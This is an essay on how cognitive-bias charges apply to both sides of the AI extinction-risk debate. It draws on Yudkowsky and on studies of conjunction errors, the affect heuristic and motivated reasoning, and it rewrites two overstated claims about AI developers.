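Yudkowsky worried that teaching people about biases could make them worse at changing their minds. He describes experiments in which Charles Taber and Milton Lodge gave students arguments about gun control and affirmative action. The students spent more time attacking arguments they disagreed with, and those who knew more about politics were more prone to this. Learning the name of another bias gives a person one more objection to use against unwelcome evidence. Yudkowsky calls awareness of human fallibility "dangerous knowledge" for anyone who remembers only their opponents' fallibility, and recommends inspecting one's own ideas as hard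 as theirs.

Most charges of bias against one side of the AI debate have a counterpart against the other. It is a guess that people dismiss extinction because it has never happened, and also a guess that they fear AI because of films. A critic who accepts one of these explanations without an experiment can't reasonably demand an experiment for the other.

Detailed stories can make both catastrophe and safety seem more likely than they are. A story in which catastrophe follows from seven steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of coming true, but people tend to guess higher. The same error can affect someone who relies on seven safeguards that must all work, and Yudkowsky warns that overly detailed reassurances can create a false sense of safety. People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. If there are seven independent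 routes to disaster, each with a 10% chance, the chance of disaster is 52%. The critic has to check whether the argument needs every step to happen or only one to know which error is relevant.

Feelings about a technology can also influence both camps. Yudkowsky cites experiments by Melissa Finucane and colleagues in which people who read that a technology was more beneficial also judged it less risky, and people who read that it was riskier judged it less beneficial, although the information gave them no reason to. An enthusiast might therefore underrate the danger of AI, and someone who dislikes AI might overrate it. Yudkowsky admits that he once expected the largest benefits of all from AI and felt no anxiety about it, but became worried after studying the problem more closely. A critic could attribute his first view to enthusiasm or his second to years spent on disasters, but neither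 explanation would show which view was correct.

People who call a risk estimate biased most often point to the estimator's motives. A developer may own shares in an AI company, and a safety researcher may have a salary, a reputation and a sense of purpose that depend on AI being dangerous. Anyone who discounts the developer's risk estimate of 1% because of the shares should apply the same rule to the researcher's estimate of 20%.

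The same rule can produce different discounts, because one person may have far more at stake, or past forecasts may show that one group errs more often in the direction it prefers. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the participants most worried about AI made one measured error, but it concerned other people's opinions rather than the danger.

### Two claims about AI developers, rewritten

Consider the sentence "AI developers underestimate the risk of extinction because of optimism bias." It asserts that developers' estimates are too low, that developers have the bias, and that the bias is the cause. The research supports only this much:

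People often rate their own risk of common misfortunes as below average, partly for statistical reasons, but no published study has shown that AI developers underestimate the risk of extinction.

A second example is "Sunk costs blind AI companies to the dangers of models they have spent years building." "Blind" turns a finding about decisions into a claim about beliefs, and "AI companies" extends it to people whom nobody has tested. A more accurate version is:

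In hypothetical choices, people are slightly more willing to continue with something they have paid for. Past spending might therefore change a close decision about an AI model, but there is no good evidence that it lowers developers' estimates of the danger.
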